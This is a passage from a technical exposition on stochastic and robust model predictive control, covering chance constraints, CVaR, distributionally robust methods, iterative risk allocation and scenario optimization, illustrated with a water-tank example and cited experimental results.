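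Wang and Gros (2021) object in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* that this approach makes the per-step limits nearly hard as the run gets longer and ignores how violations cluster in time. How much the clustering matters depends on the system. If errors fade slowly, one gust of wind can keep an aircraft outside its limits for many steps, and the union bound counts every one of them. In the tank, errors of 1.97 cm are so rare that only about one in a hundred directly follows another. The union bound is therefore almost exact for a planned level that stays at its cap, and a better calculation would raise the 8.03 only slightly.

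Wang and Gros directly constrain the probability of completing the whole mission safely. Under a fixed policy (a rule that sets the input for each state), this probability stays constant on average. If a policy has a 99% chance of completing a run safely, then halfway through, the chance will be higher in some runs and lower in others, but the average, counting failed runs as zero, will still be 99%. At each step, their controller may switch to a new policy if its chance of finishing safely from the current state is at least a set fraction of the old policy's chance. Keeping the old policy always passes this test, so the controller always has a permitted option. The guaranteed probability for the whole mission is the initial probability multiplied by all of these fractions.

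Wang and Gros tested the method on an 11-step mission with an initial probability of 98% and a fraction of 0.99 at each of the ten updates, which guarantees an 88.63% chance of success. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded. They attribute the gap to their conservative method of sampling disturbances. Long missions would need fractions much closer to 1. To keep the chance of success from falling below 99% over 1,000 steps, starting from 99.5%, each update could reduce the remaining chance by only about 5 millionths of its value, and the controller has to estimate that chance by simulation.

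*Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) also gives a single guarantee for the whole run. It computes its margins in advance from sampled disturbances, so the planner needs no extra calculation during operation, but the guarantee holds only when assessed from the starting state.

### When the next plan does not exist

Robust caps loosen enough from one step to the next for the controller to repair its old plan, but quantile caps do not. In the table above, the quantile cap on a given step rises by only 0.08, from 9.26 to 9.34, as that step goes from two steps ahead to one. Repairing the plan after a disturbance w moves the planned level by 0.5w. If the old plan sat at its cap, any disturbance above about 0.16 pushes the repaired plan over the new cap. Disturbances that large occur on about a third of steps.

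The tank's planner can usually find a different plan by draining more. But if the pump could remove only 0.5 cm per step, then after the controller aimed for 9.34, the level would be above 9.84 about one time in ten. No permitted input could then bring the next planned level back to 9.34, so the planning problem would have no solution even though nothing unusual had happened.

Lorenzen and colleagues treat the old plan failing to carry over and no plan existing at all as separate problems. Their controller limits the probability of the old plan failing to a level the engineer chooses. It also constrains the first step so that, under every allowed disturbance, the system stays in states from which some plan exists. This requires bounded disturbances, because no such constraint could cover every disturbance under Gaussian noise.

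Köhler and colleagues compare two other remedies, which base the probability on different information. *Robust-stochastic MPC* starts each plan from the measured state. It uses a quantile for the next disturbance and the worst case for all later ones, so it also needs a bounded disturbance set. If the tank's Gaussian is cut off at −1 and 1, the caps become 9.36, 8.86 and 8.61, falling towards 8.36. Each is 0.36 cm above the matching robust cap. As before, the controller can keep aiming for the first cap, 9.36. The chance of overflow at the next step is at most 5%, whatever level the controller has just measured.

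*Indirect feedback MPC*, the method of Hewing and colleagues, starts each new plan from the state predicted by the previous plan rather than the measured state. Disturbances therefore cannot make the planning problem infeasible, even if they are unbounded. The measurement still affects the choice of plan through the cost function, and the pump still receives the correction for the error. But the 95% guarantee now holds only as judged from the initial state. With the same cut-off disturbances, the planned level settles at about 9.27.

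The robust-stochastic version therefore gives the tank both a higher level and a more useful guarantee, because the cut-off on disturbances is fairly tight. If rare disturbances could reach 5 in either direction, the standard deviation would hardly change, but the later caps would fall towards 4.34. Köhler and colleagues show that this extra caution can become arbitrarily large as the disturbance set grows. They also describe systems in which a disturbance takes more than one step to reach the constrained quantity. A push on a cart, for example, changes its speed first and its position later. In such systems, the quantile for the next step is zero and every later step is planned for the worst case, so it makes no difference whether the engineer chooses 70% or 99%.

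They tested both methods on a chain of four integrators, in which each quantity drives the next and most of the disturbance's effect on the limited quantity is delayed. The first test required the limit to hold with 70% probability while the controller kept the system near a target. The second required 90%, with an objective that, like the tank's, always pushed the system towards the limit. A third controller, *multi-step MPC*, bases its probabilities on a state measured up to a chosen number of steps ago. Objective values in the first test are relative to the best unconstrained linear feedback. The second test's figures are the average distance below a limit of 0.1. Smaller is better in both tests.

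| Controller | Cost, first test | Violations, first test | Distance below limit, second test | Violations, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect feedback | 1.00 | 27.08% | 0.0171 | 9.485% |
| Multi-step | 1.09 | 5.75% | 0.0041 | 0.008% |
| Robust-stochastic | 1.20 | 0.00% | 0.0006 | 0.005% |

In the first test, the robust-stochastic controller used none of its 30% violation allowance, which worsened its performance. In the second, it ran closer to the limit than indirect feedback did but crossed it far less often. Starting each plan from a fresh measurement helped more in that test than being allowed to violate the limit.

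### The flat tire objection

A probability judged from the start of a run can be of little use later on. Suppose the tank uses indirect feedback with the full Gaussian, and a series of inflows has pushed the level to 10.6 while the planned level is 9.24. The correction will halve the error from 1.36 to 0.68, and the tank will overflow again if the next disturbance is above 0.08, which has a probability of 42%. Because the tank's objective is a plain sum of levels, the measurement does not cause the planner to lower the planned level. The 5% guarantee is still formally correct, because it averages over all the runs that could have happened.

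Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, compare this to a driver with a puncture. A low chance of a flat tire, calculated before the trip, is no help once the tire is flat. They also find it absurd that a controller cannot start from a state because no permitted plan exists, yet can continue from the same state later by planning from an imaginary state.

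Some controllers partly meet this objection. They plan from the measured state when that gives a permitted plan, and from the predicted state otherwise. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) proves that its chance constraints then hold when the probabilities are conditioned on the most recent measured state that allowed a plan. After a large disturbance, that state may be several steps old.

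Fiacchini and colleagues use a planner that always starts from the measured state and can stretch the limits when necessary. It multiplies them by a factor of 1 or more, with a heavy penalty on any factor above 1. The chance constraint then applies to the stretched limits, given the state just measured. They prove that, under conditions on the noise and the cost, the expected factor tends to 1.

In simulations of a two-state system, the new controller made no difference far from the limits, where its average cost was 2,951 and a standard fallback scheme's was 2,956. Near the edge of what the standard scheme could handle, the new controller's cost was 8,584, compared with 11,085 for the standard scheme. From a state where the standard scheme had no plan, the new controller brought the system back, but with violations. When its input was strictly limited, the system was outside the planner's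 state limits for the first four steps of all 1,000 runs.

This scheme represents the current risk more accurately, but its guarantee is weaker in another way. It stretches the limit only in the planning problem, which doesn't change the fact that a tank overflows at, say, 10 cm. If the measured level is far too high, the scheme guarantees only that the controller is bringing the level back to the limits as its cost function directs.

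### How large is the overflow?

A chance constraint limits how often violations happen but not how large they are. Suppose the tank's error is zero on 96% of steps, but on the other 4% a valve sticks and the error is 4 cm. A 95% chance constraint then requires no margin. The planned level can be right at the limit of 10, and the tank goes 4 cm over whenever the valve sticks. The constraint would allow the same plan if the error were 40 cm.

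*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) accounts for the size of a violation by averaging the worst outcomes. The 5% CVaR is the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes. With the stuck valve, these are 4% at 4 cm and 1% at zero, which average 3.2 cm. Requiring the CVaR of the level to be at most 10 cm therefore caps the planned level at 6.8 cm. A stuck valve still causes an overflow, but of only 0.8 cm.

For the Gaussian tank, the worst 5% of errors average 0.95 cm, compared with a quantile of 0.76 cm. Limiting CVaR therefore lowers the cap from 9.24 to 9.05 cm, and the tank overflows on about 2% of steps. A limit on CVaR always implies the matching chance constraint, because the mean of the worst 5% cannot be lower than the point where the worst 5% begins. CVaR is also often easier to compute with. *Safe and Stable Control Synthesis for Uncertain System Models* (2022) notes that chance constraints do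 not in general give a convex set of permitted plans, and credits Nemirovski and Shapiro with using CVaR as a conservative convex substitute.

Schießl, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints*, use CVaR instead of the quantile as the margin in indirect feedback MPC. Their proof works for any measure of risk with two properties: adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk, and making every outcome worse never lowers the risk. Because of the first property, the engineer can separate the known plan from the random error and still compute the margins in advance, usually by simulation. They prove that a permitted plan always exists and that the running system meets the risk limit at each step. As in the original method, they assess the risk from the start of the run.

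### When the probabilities are wrong

All these margins depend on the distribution of the disturbance, which an engineer normally has to estimate. Suppose the tank's disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of the assumed 0.4. With the planned level at 9.24, overflows then happen on about 14% of steps instead of 5%. With the cap of 8.03, which was meant to keep the risk over 1,000 steps to 1%, the risk at each step rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 450, and the risk over the run rises to more than 80%. The increase is much greater in the second case because very small probabilities depend on the far tail of the distribution, where even a modest error in the spread changes them by a large factor.

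*Distributionally robust* MPC protects against this by requiring the constraint to hold for every distribution in a set, usually all those within a chosen distance of the observed data. The most common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average distance one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. *Data-driven distributionally robust MPC using the Wasserstein metric* (2021) presents the method as a way to avoid both the caution of robust MPC and the reliance of stochastic MPC on a distribution that may be wrong.

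If the tank has a CVaR limit and the distribution of the error can differ from the estimate by an average of 0.02 cm, the most harmful change leaves 95% of outcomes alone and raises the worst 5% by 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4 cm. The cap then falls from 9.05 to 8.65 cm. At a 1% risk level, the same average difference would add 2 cm to the margin, so protecting against a wrong distribution requires a larger extra margin when the permitted risk is smaller.

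Chen and Doerschel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies*, build their set of possible distributions from the most recent disturbances, because the real distribution may change over time. Their planner optimizes the feedback along with the plan. In their simulations, it could start from more states and performed better on average than a tube controller with the same kind of protection.

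The guarantee now holds if the true distribution lies inside the set, and the engineer must choose the set's size. The set is more likely to contain the true distribution if the radius is larger or there is more data. *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (2026) assumes that it does, citing statistical results that show this holds with high probability. *Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Data-enabled Predictive Control* (2020) treats the radius as a setting the user adjusts to get the desired robustness.

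## How much performance does the safety margin cost?

How much a margin reduces performance depends on how much the controller could have gained by using the space the margin rules out. In the tank, the best plan always puts the level at the cap, so every centimetre of margin lowers the average level by a centimetre. If the aim were to hold the level at 5, a margin of 2 cm would not reduce performance at all. Economists use the term *shadow price* for the amount the best achievable score improves per unit that a limit is loosened. For a small margin, the loss in performance is roughly the margin multiplied by the shadow price.

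Comparison with the planner that ignored disturbances overstates the performance lost to caution, because that planner kept the level near 10 on average but overflowed on about half the steps. A controller given every disturbance in advance could hold the level at exactly 10 and never overflow. The controller with the 95% chance constraint settles 0.76 cm lower and still overflows on 5% of steps, both because the next disturbance is unknown.

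### A budget for bad luck

In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) studied how much performance an optimizer must give up when many of the numbers in its problem may be wrong at once. Their method requires the plan to satisfy its constraints even if any Γ of the uncertain numbers take their worst values while the rest are as expected. Γ is called the budget of uncertainty, and it ranges from zero, which ignores the uncertainty, to the count of all uncertain numbers, which protects against every one taking its worst value at once.

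The best-known example in "The Price of Robustness" (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) is a knapsack problem. A planner chooses from 200 items to load as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000, and each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than its label. Protecting against every item being 10% too heavy reduces the value loaded by 5.5%. Protecting against any 37 or so items being 10% too heavy reduces it by only 1.54%, and the chance of an overload is then at most 0.57%, provided the errors are independent and symmetric.

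The saving comes from errors cancelling. The worst case for a sum of n errors grows in proportion to n, but the typical spread of the sum grows only as √n. For a risk of about half a percent, the budget has to be roughly two and a half times √n, which is 18% of the items when there are 200 and under 2% when there are 20,000. There is no saving for the tank, because its level at the next step depends on a single disturbance, so a budget of one is already the worst case. The saving also disappears if the errors have a common cause. If a faulty scale made every label 10% too low, a load planned with a budget of 37 would be well over the limit.

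### Comfort against energy

Oldewurtel, Parisio and colleagues measured the tradeoff between energy use and comfort in heating and cooling in *Use of model predictive control and weather forecasts for energy efficient building climate control* (2012). They simulated rooms in several European cities over the weather of 2007, using archived forecasts. The controller planned 24 hours ahead and tried to minimize energy use while keeping the temperature within comfort bounds. They counted violations in kelvin-hours (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the bounds for one hour) and took about 70 a year as the amount building standards would tolerate.

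Standard MPC, which plans as if the forecast were correct, exceeded that allowance. A version with chance constraints stayed under it in all six buildings tested and used about the same energy or less. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin, because the chance-constrained controller also planned its own future corrections. Oldewurtel and colleagues then varied the permitted risk in one building in Lugano. Cutting violations from 70 to 40 kelvin-hours a year took 10% more energy.

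Without the planned corrections, the margin grew quickly with the horizon and held the temperature far from its bounds, which used a lot of energy. Forecast quality also mattered. When the researchers replaced the weather service's forecast with a repeat of the previous 24 hours, all six buildings used clearly more energy, and two had much larger violations.

### Back-off

Process engineers call the distance between a plant's operating target and the nearest limit the *back-off*. They set it by how much the plant varies, so for a Gaussian error it equals the quantile margin from a chance constraint.

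Suppose the tank's correction removes only a tenth of the error at each step. With the same Gaussian disturbances as before, the error has a standard deviation of 0.92, so the target has to be 8.49 for a 5% risk. Switching to the usual correction, which removes half the error, lets the operators raise the target to 9.24. Richalet and colleagues justified their distillation controller by this kind of gain.

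The tank still overflows on 5% of steps because the higher target uses up the whole improvement in control. If the operators had left the target at 8.49, the better controller would have cut overflows to about 1 step in 1,850. Better control therefore makes a plant safer only if someone decides to use part of the improvement for safety.

### Lap times before and after learning

In racing, the fastest line runs close to the edge of the track and to the limit of the tires' grip, where models are least accurate. Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars*, simulated a car whose true parameters differed from the controller's physics model by up to 15%. After one lap, they modeled the difference between predicted and actual motion with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives each prediction with an uncertainty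 estimate, which is larger where there is less data. The planner added the learned correction to its model and narrowed the track according to the remaining uncertainty.

The results below are averages over 200 runs with random noise. The first row excludes eight runs in which the car lost the track completely. The violation figures are the average squared amount by which the car exceeded the track limit, in thousandths.

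| Controller | Lap time | Track violations | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics model only | 9.55 s | 65.11 | 1.20 |
| With learning, full version | 8.80 s | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| With learning, fast version | 8.90 s | 1.20 | 0.28 |
| True model | 8.76 s | 2.88 | 0.33 |

Laps took 0.79 seconds (9%) longer with the wrong model than with the true one. The cautious controller with the full learned model added only 0.04 seconds (0.5%) and kept to the track better. Even the "true" model has some error because it advances in coarse time steps, and the learned models partly corrected for this. However, the full version took 102 milliseconds on average to find a plan, and the limit was 30. The fast version met the limit and added 0.14 seconds a lap.

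The safety margin in this experiment was only one standard deviation of the predicted position error, and it applied only to the first 15 of the 30 planned steps. Under the method's formula, a margin of that size guarantees only a 39% chance of being within the limits at a given step, though the chance is nearer 84% when the limit is a single straight edge. A margin large enough to guarantee 99% would have reduced performance more.

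Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, repeated the test with real miniature cars. Over 20 laps with the physics model and no margin, the car averaged 10.32 seconds per lap and had several small collisions with the track boundary. Over another 20 with the learned model and a margin, it averaged 9.61 seconds and drove much more consistently, while the average model error fell from 0.73 to 0.33. The best lap improved less, from 9.65 to 9.27 seconds, which the researchers attributed to caution. The controller without a margin often reached higher top speeds but then had trouble braking for slow corners.

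Neither experiment tested the learned model without a margin, or a margin without the learned model, so we can't tell how much the margin alone affected lap times. The experiments do show that a controller with a safety margin and a good model can be both faster and safer than one with no margin and a bad model.

### Margins that shrink with learning

The margin in these controllers follows the estimated error of the model. The tank shows how this works. Suppose an unmetered pipe adds a constant but unknown amount at each step, which the engineer believes to be zero give or take a standard deviation of 0.6 cm. The random disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.4 cm on top of that. Each measurement tells the controller something about the pipe. It subtracts its current estimate of the inflow from the plan and keeps a margin for what it still doesn't know:

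```
margin = 1.645 × √( 0.4² + V(n) )
V(n)   = 1 / ( 1/0.6² + n/0.4² )
```

V(n) is the remaining variance of the estimate after n measurements. The margin for the next step starts at 1.19 cm and falls to 0.86 cm after one measurement and 0.69 cm after ten. It never falls below 0.66 cm, because data about the pipe doesn't help predict the random part.

Because only part of the error can be learned, the learnable and unlearnable parts can have different margins. *Stochastic MPC with robustness to bounded parametric uncertainty* (Arcari, Iannelli and colleagues, 2022) plans for the worst case over the unknown parameters and uses a probabilistic margin for the noise. It argues that planning for the worst case in both is too conservative when the engineer knows something about the noise.

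Racing controllers tend to use a better model to drive faster, much as plant operators use steadier control to raise yield. In *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing* (2023), Xue, Zhu and colleagues ran a full-scale race car that moved towards its handling limit in small steps as it learned. In *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025), correcting the model online let the controller accelerate and brake harder than ordinary MPC did.

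A shrinking margin is only as reliable as the error estimate behind it. If someone opens the pipe further after 100 measurements, the formula above still gives 0.66 cm, although the model is now wrong. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (Li, 2025) handles such changes by adding two margins. The first comes from a learned set of prediction errors, which the controller updates periodically by searching for the most destabilizing combinations of disturbances and parameters. The second adjusts according to how often the system has broken its limits. In simulations of a power converter with changing parameters, the method hit its target violation rate and had a significantly lower average cost than the robust and stochastic controllers it was compared with.

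Part of that saving probably comes from using the whole risk allowance. In the first test by Köhler and colleagues, the robust-stochastic controller used none of it. Li's second margin closes this kind of gap between allowed and actual risk, but it is adjusted using past violations, so it is suitable only for limits the system can occasionally cross.

More detailed data can also shrink the margin. Suppose the tank's disturbance is close to +0.4 half the time and close to −0.4 the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around each value. An engineer who knows only the overall mean and variance, and uses Chebyshev's inequality, needs a 95% margin of 1.80 cm for the next step. One who knows about the two clusters needs 0.56 cm. In *Online Learning Based Risk-Averse Stochastic MPC of Constrained Linear Uncertain Systems*, Ning and You (2020) have the controller find such clusters and update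 them as it runs. In their simulations, this was less conservative than using the overall mean and covariance. They also point out that if new data make the margin larger during operation, the old plan may break the new caps, and the proof of recursive feasibility no longer holds. Their controller therefore restricts which updates it accepts.

### When feedback is enough

Many controllers work without a calculated safety margin. Suppose a planner is trying to hold a tank's level at 5 cm, and the pump moves 20% more liquid than the model assumes. Starting from 8 cm, the planner commands a 3 cm drop, but the pump removes 3.6 cm. The next levels are 4.4, 5.12 and 4.98 cm. Each error is a fifth the size of the previous one, so the level settles at 5 cm even though the model never improves. With this planner, the level would also settle there for any pump that moved less than twice the commanded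 amount.

This works because the error is proportional to the input, so it vanishes at the target, where the pump is off. A constant leak of 0.3 cm per step would leave the level at 4.7 cm. If the target were the limit of 10 cm, then from a level of 8 cm the planner would order 2 cm, the pump would add 2.4 cm, and the tank would overflow before the next measurement could correct the error.

Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, prove a general version for nonlinear systems. They show that MPC with an uncorrected nominal model still brings the system to its target under several conditions:

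- The model's parameters are close enough to the true ones.
- The mismatch does not move the point at which the system rests. The leak breaks this condition.
- The inputs are away from their limits at the target, so the controller can correct in either direction.
- There are no explicit limits on the state and no outside disturbances.

The controller's performance loss can be bounded relative to an ideal controller that knows the true model and plans over an unlimited future. A longer horizon improves this bound if the model is perfect, but when the model is wrong, a suggested starting point for tuning is the horizon that minimizes the bound.

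In *The Stochastic Robustness of Nominal and Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, McAllister and Rawlings (2023) found that nominal MPC, like stochastic MPC, can keep the expected distance from the target small when random disturbances are small enough. This guarantee does not bound how often a system crosses a hard limit when its objective pushes it toward that limit.

In the simulated race without noise, the controller with the wrong physics model had a violation score of 4.77, and the controller with the true model had a similar score of 4.50. With noise, the wrong-model controller's score rose to 65.11, while the true-model controller's fell to 2.88.

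Commercial practice lies somewhere in between, usually with a safety margin that isn't calculated. Oldewurtel and colleagues wrote in 2012 that virtually all commercial MPC planned as if its predictions were correct, and that engineers usually dealt with the resulting violations by tightening the bounds by hand.

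## What happens to the margin when the optimizer searches harder?

A margin only limits a planner that comes up against it, and a planner that searches poorly may rarely do so. Suppose a crude planner for the Gaussian tank draws some levels at random between 5 cm and the 95% cap of 9.24 cm, then holds the tank at the highest one. Its results change as it tries more levels:

| Levels tried | Average level held | Steps that overflow |
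|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.12 cm | 0.2% |
| 10 | 8.85 cm | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.20 cm | 4.2% |
| Full optimization | 9.24 cm | 5% |

Harder search makes the tank fuller and riskier, but the risk never passes 5% because the planner's choice doesn't affect the error and the engineer calculated the cap from the error's true distribution. If the planner instead chooses between plans using uncertain estimates, harder search can push the risk well past 5%.

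### Using up the risk allowance

Good plans usually lie at the edge of what the limits permit. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari, 2017) gives this as the reason uncertain limits are so hard to handle.

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems with Constraints on Probability*, built a method around it. They imagine a race car that must keep its chance of hitting a wall below 0.1% over a whole race. An equal margin everywhere wastes risk on the straights, where driving closer to the wall saves no time. A good driver leaves less room at the corners and more elsewhere. Their algorithm, *iterative risk allocation*, does the same for the steps of a plan:

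1. Give every step an equal share of the permitted risk, and find the best plan with the resulting margins.
2. Wherever the plan stays clear of its tightened limit, cut that step's share towards the risk the plan really runs there.
3. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps where the plan touches its limit, and plan again.
4. Stop when the plan no longer improves noticeably.

Suppose the tank must have at most a 1% chance of overflowing during a run of 100 steps, but high levels are only useful in the last 10. Dividing the allowed risk equally gives each step 0.01%, which requires a margin of 1.72 cm. Moving almost all of it to the last 10 steps gives each of them 0.1% and cuts the margin to 1.43 cm. The guarantee is still 1%, but the real chance of an overflow rises from about 0.1% to nearly 1% because the first plan left most of the allowed risk unused.

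Ono and Williams found a similar effect in simulations of an underwater vehicle mapping the floor of Monterey Bay. The vehicle had to fly low over the seafloor with at most a 5% chance of hitting it over 20 steps. They compared their method with two others. One was an older method that used a very cautious bound, and the other was *particle control*, which optimizes the plan directly against a set of sampled disturbances. They tested each plan on 100,000 simulated runs.

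| Method | Average planned altitude (lower is better) | Chance of hitting the seafloor | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older cautious bound | 99.3 | under 0.001% | 1.9 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 55.2 | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
| Particle control, 20 samples | 51.1 | 8.5% | 481.2 s |

The older method was thousands of times safer than the operators had asked for. Better optimization traded most of that extra safety for performance, while staying within the limit. The same thing happened in a version for MPC. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams report that, on average over 237 random problems, their method used about a quarter of the older method's control effort and had a failure probability of 3.78%. They also prove that permitting more risk at any step can never worsen the best achievable cost, so an optimizer gains nothing by leaving risk unused.

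### The optimizer's curse

Particle control broke the 5% limit because it chose its plan using only 20 samples. Some plans looked safe only because they happened to suit the 20 disturbances drawn, and searching for the lowest altitude favours those plans.

This selection error is called the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose several possible pumping schedules for the tank all need a margin of 0.76 cm to keep the overflow risk at 5%. The engineer doesn't know this and estimates each schedule's margin from data, with a standard error of 0.1 cm. The planner picks the schedule with the smallest estimate because it allows the fullest tank.

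| Schedules compared | Average shortfall in the chosen margin | Steps that overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 5% |
| 10 | 0.15 cm | 10% |
| 100 | 0.25 cm | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 cm | 17% |

Each estimate is right on average, and the bias comes entirely from choosing the lowest one. The crude planner's risk is capped at 5%, but the risk here is not, and searching has no benefit because the schedules are equally good.

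A planner with an accurate model of its own estimation errors could avoid this. Because all the variation here comes from noise, it would use 0.76 cm for every schedule. The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 AI Safety Camp project, argues more generally that if a planner corrects each score for its likely error and then picks the best corrected score, the outcome is, on average, no worse than that score. But the correction depends on the planner's assumptions about how large the errors are. If those assumptions are wrong, the corrected scores contain errors too, and choosing the highest brings the bias back.

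### Sampling the disturbances

The *scenario approach* deals with selection error without needing such beliefs. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, introduced it as a way to optimize under uncertain limits. The planner draws N disturbances, called scenarios, and finds the best plan that respects the limits under all of them:

```
minimize    c·x
subject to  x respects the limits under w(1), ..., w(N)
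```

Here x is a list of d decision variables, and c·x is the cost. (Any convex cost can be written this way with one extra variable.) Let V be the probability that a new disturbance makes the chosen plan break a limit. V is itself random, because an unlucky set of scenarios can lead to a bad plan. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that for any violation level ε

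```
Pr[ V > ε ]  ≤  sum over i = 0, ..., d−1 of  C(N,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(N−i)
```

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The result rests on these assumptions:

- The scenarios are independent and come from the same distribution as the disturbances the plan will face. Nobody needs to know what that distribution is.
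- For each disturbance, the set of plans that respect the limits is convex. The limits may depend on the disturbance in any way.
- The planning problem has a solution for every set of scenarios. If several plans tie for best, a fixed rule must choose between them.

The proof depends on *support constraints*, which are scenarios whose removal would change the chosen plan. A convex problem has at most d of them, however many scenarios the planner uses. For problems that always have exactly d, the bound is an equality, so no bound that depends only on N and d can be tighter.

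A counting argument bounds the average of V. *On the expected probability of constraint violation in sampled convex programs* (2009) uses this kind of argument to derive an exact expression for that average. Suppose we draw N+1 disturbances, hold one out and plan with the rest. If the plan fails on the held-out disturbance, adding that disturbance back would change the plan, so it is a support constraint of the full set. At most d of the N+1 disturbances are support constraints, and each disturbance is equally likely to be held out, so the expected violation probability is at most d/(N+1).

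With 1,000 scenarios, the bound is about 1% for 10 decision variables and about 10% for 100. It grows with the number of variables because each one gives the planner another way to fit its plan to the particular scenarios drawn. It does not depend on the number of plans compared, which is infinite in both cases.

An engineer who wants a firm guarantee can use a simpler sufficient condition, which Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, state as

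```
N  ≥  (2/ε) ( ln(1/β) + d )
```

Here β is the permitted chance that V exceeds ε. For a violation level of 5% and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, the condition requires 953 scenarios for 10 variables and 4,553 for 100. Raising the confidence adds few scenarios because β appears inside a logarithm. Solving the binomial bound directly gives smaller numbers. For 10 variables, a 5% level and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵, Campi and Garatti get 581 scenarios, compared with 861 under the simpler condition.

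The tank's cap is a single decision variable, so the binomial bound requires 270 independent samples of the error for the 5% level and 1 − 10⁻⁶ confidence. The planner sets its margin to the largest error in the sample, which averages about 1.3 cm. The cap is then about 8.7 cm, half a centimetre below the 9.24 cm an engineer could use if they knew the distribution.

More data can recover part of this. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2013) describes an extension in which the planner discards some scenarios to improve its objective value, and the bound rises to account for the choice. With 1,000 samples, the tank's planner could discard the 20 largest errors and keep the same guarantee, which would raise the cap to about 9.06 cm.

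Calafiore and Fagiano (2012), in *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization*, apply the method to MPC by drawing new scenarios at every step. Their problem has one variable for each input at each step of the horizon, plus two more, so a longer horizon increases the number of scenarios that the sufficient condition requires. For the tank, that number is 1,033 with a 10-step horizon and 4,633 with a 100-step horizon. One of the two extra variables lets the planner loosen the limits so that it always has a plan, and the guarantee then covers the loosened limits.

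These numbers are often higher than necessary. Schildbach and colleagues prove that a limit involving only some of the variables needs correspondingly fewer scenarios. For example, the limit on the tank's next level depends only on the first input, however long the horizon is.

### Judging a plan after choosing it

The number of support constraints is often far below d, but the planner learns it only after solving the problem. *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2016) lets the bound depend on the number found. In the paper's example, the planner looks for the smallest sphere that contains 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions. The sphere's centre and radius make 101 variables, so the 2008 result guarantees only that at most 15.17% of new points will fall outside, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. The solution had 28 support constraints, which lowered the bound to 6.71%,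 compared with a true figure of 3.67%.

Replacing 101 with 28 in the original formula, which would give 5.97%, is invalid because the planner had 101 variables to search over. A simple solution to a complicated problem deserves a little less trust than a solution to a simple problem. The confidence figure covers the whole procedure, not just the cases in which the planner finds exactly 28 support constraints. Garatti and Campi prove in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* that the data alone cannot justify a probabilistic claim about only those cases, but that adding a mild assumption about how often each number of support constraints occurs is enough.

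Another option is to test the finished plan on new samples. If a plan respects the limits in all 270 fresh samples, its violation probability is below 5% with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. This holds whether the plan has 1 variable or 1,000, because the planner could not fit the plan to samples it had never used. But violations in the test quickly weaken the guarantee. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (Shang and You, 2019) calculates that 10 violations in 100 fresh samples guarantee only that the violation probability is below about 30%, at the same confidence. The paper gets tighter bounds by combining the test result with the number of support constraints.

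When a planner tries again after failing the test, it is searching for a plan that passes. Chamanbaz and colleagues therefore draw new samples for both planning and testing in every round, and make the test stricter to allow for repeated attempts. The stricter test needs only modestly more samples. For the tank, dividing the one-in-a-million chance of error equally among 100 attempts raises the number of test samples from 270 to 360.

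### Without convexity

Planning with a nonlinear model usually gives a non-convex problem, which can have more than d support constraints. Geng, Xie and Modarresi (2019), in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*, cite an extreme case in which every scenario is a support constraint, so the binomial bound guarantees nothing. The solver may also find only a local optimum, and the support constraints alone may not reproduce the plan it found.

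A guarantee is still possible after the fact. Suppose k of the N scenarios are enough to make the same solver produce a plan with the same cost. With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability is then at most

```
1 − ( β / (N · C(N,k)) )^(1/(N−k))
```

For 1,000 scenarios and k = 28, this gives 13.9%, about twice the convex figure in the sphere example. Later theory extends the main wait-and-judge results to nonconvex problems. In practice, it is hard to find a small enough set of scenarios. Geng and colleagues note that the only known general way to find the smallest set is to try all 2^N subsets, and they develop shortcuts for problems with suitable structure.

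### Planning with a learned model

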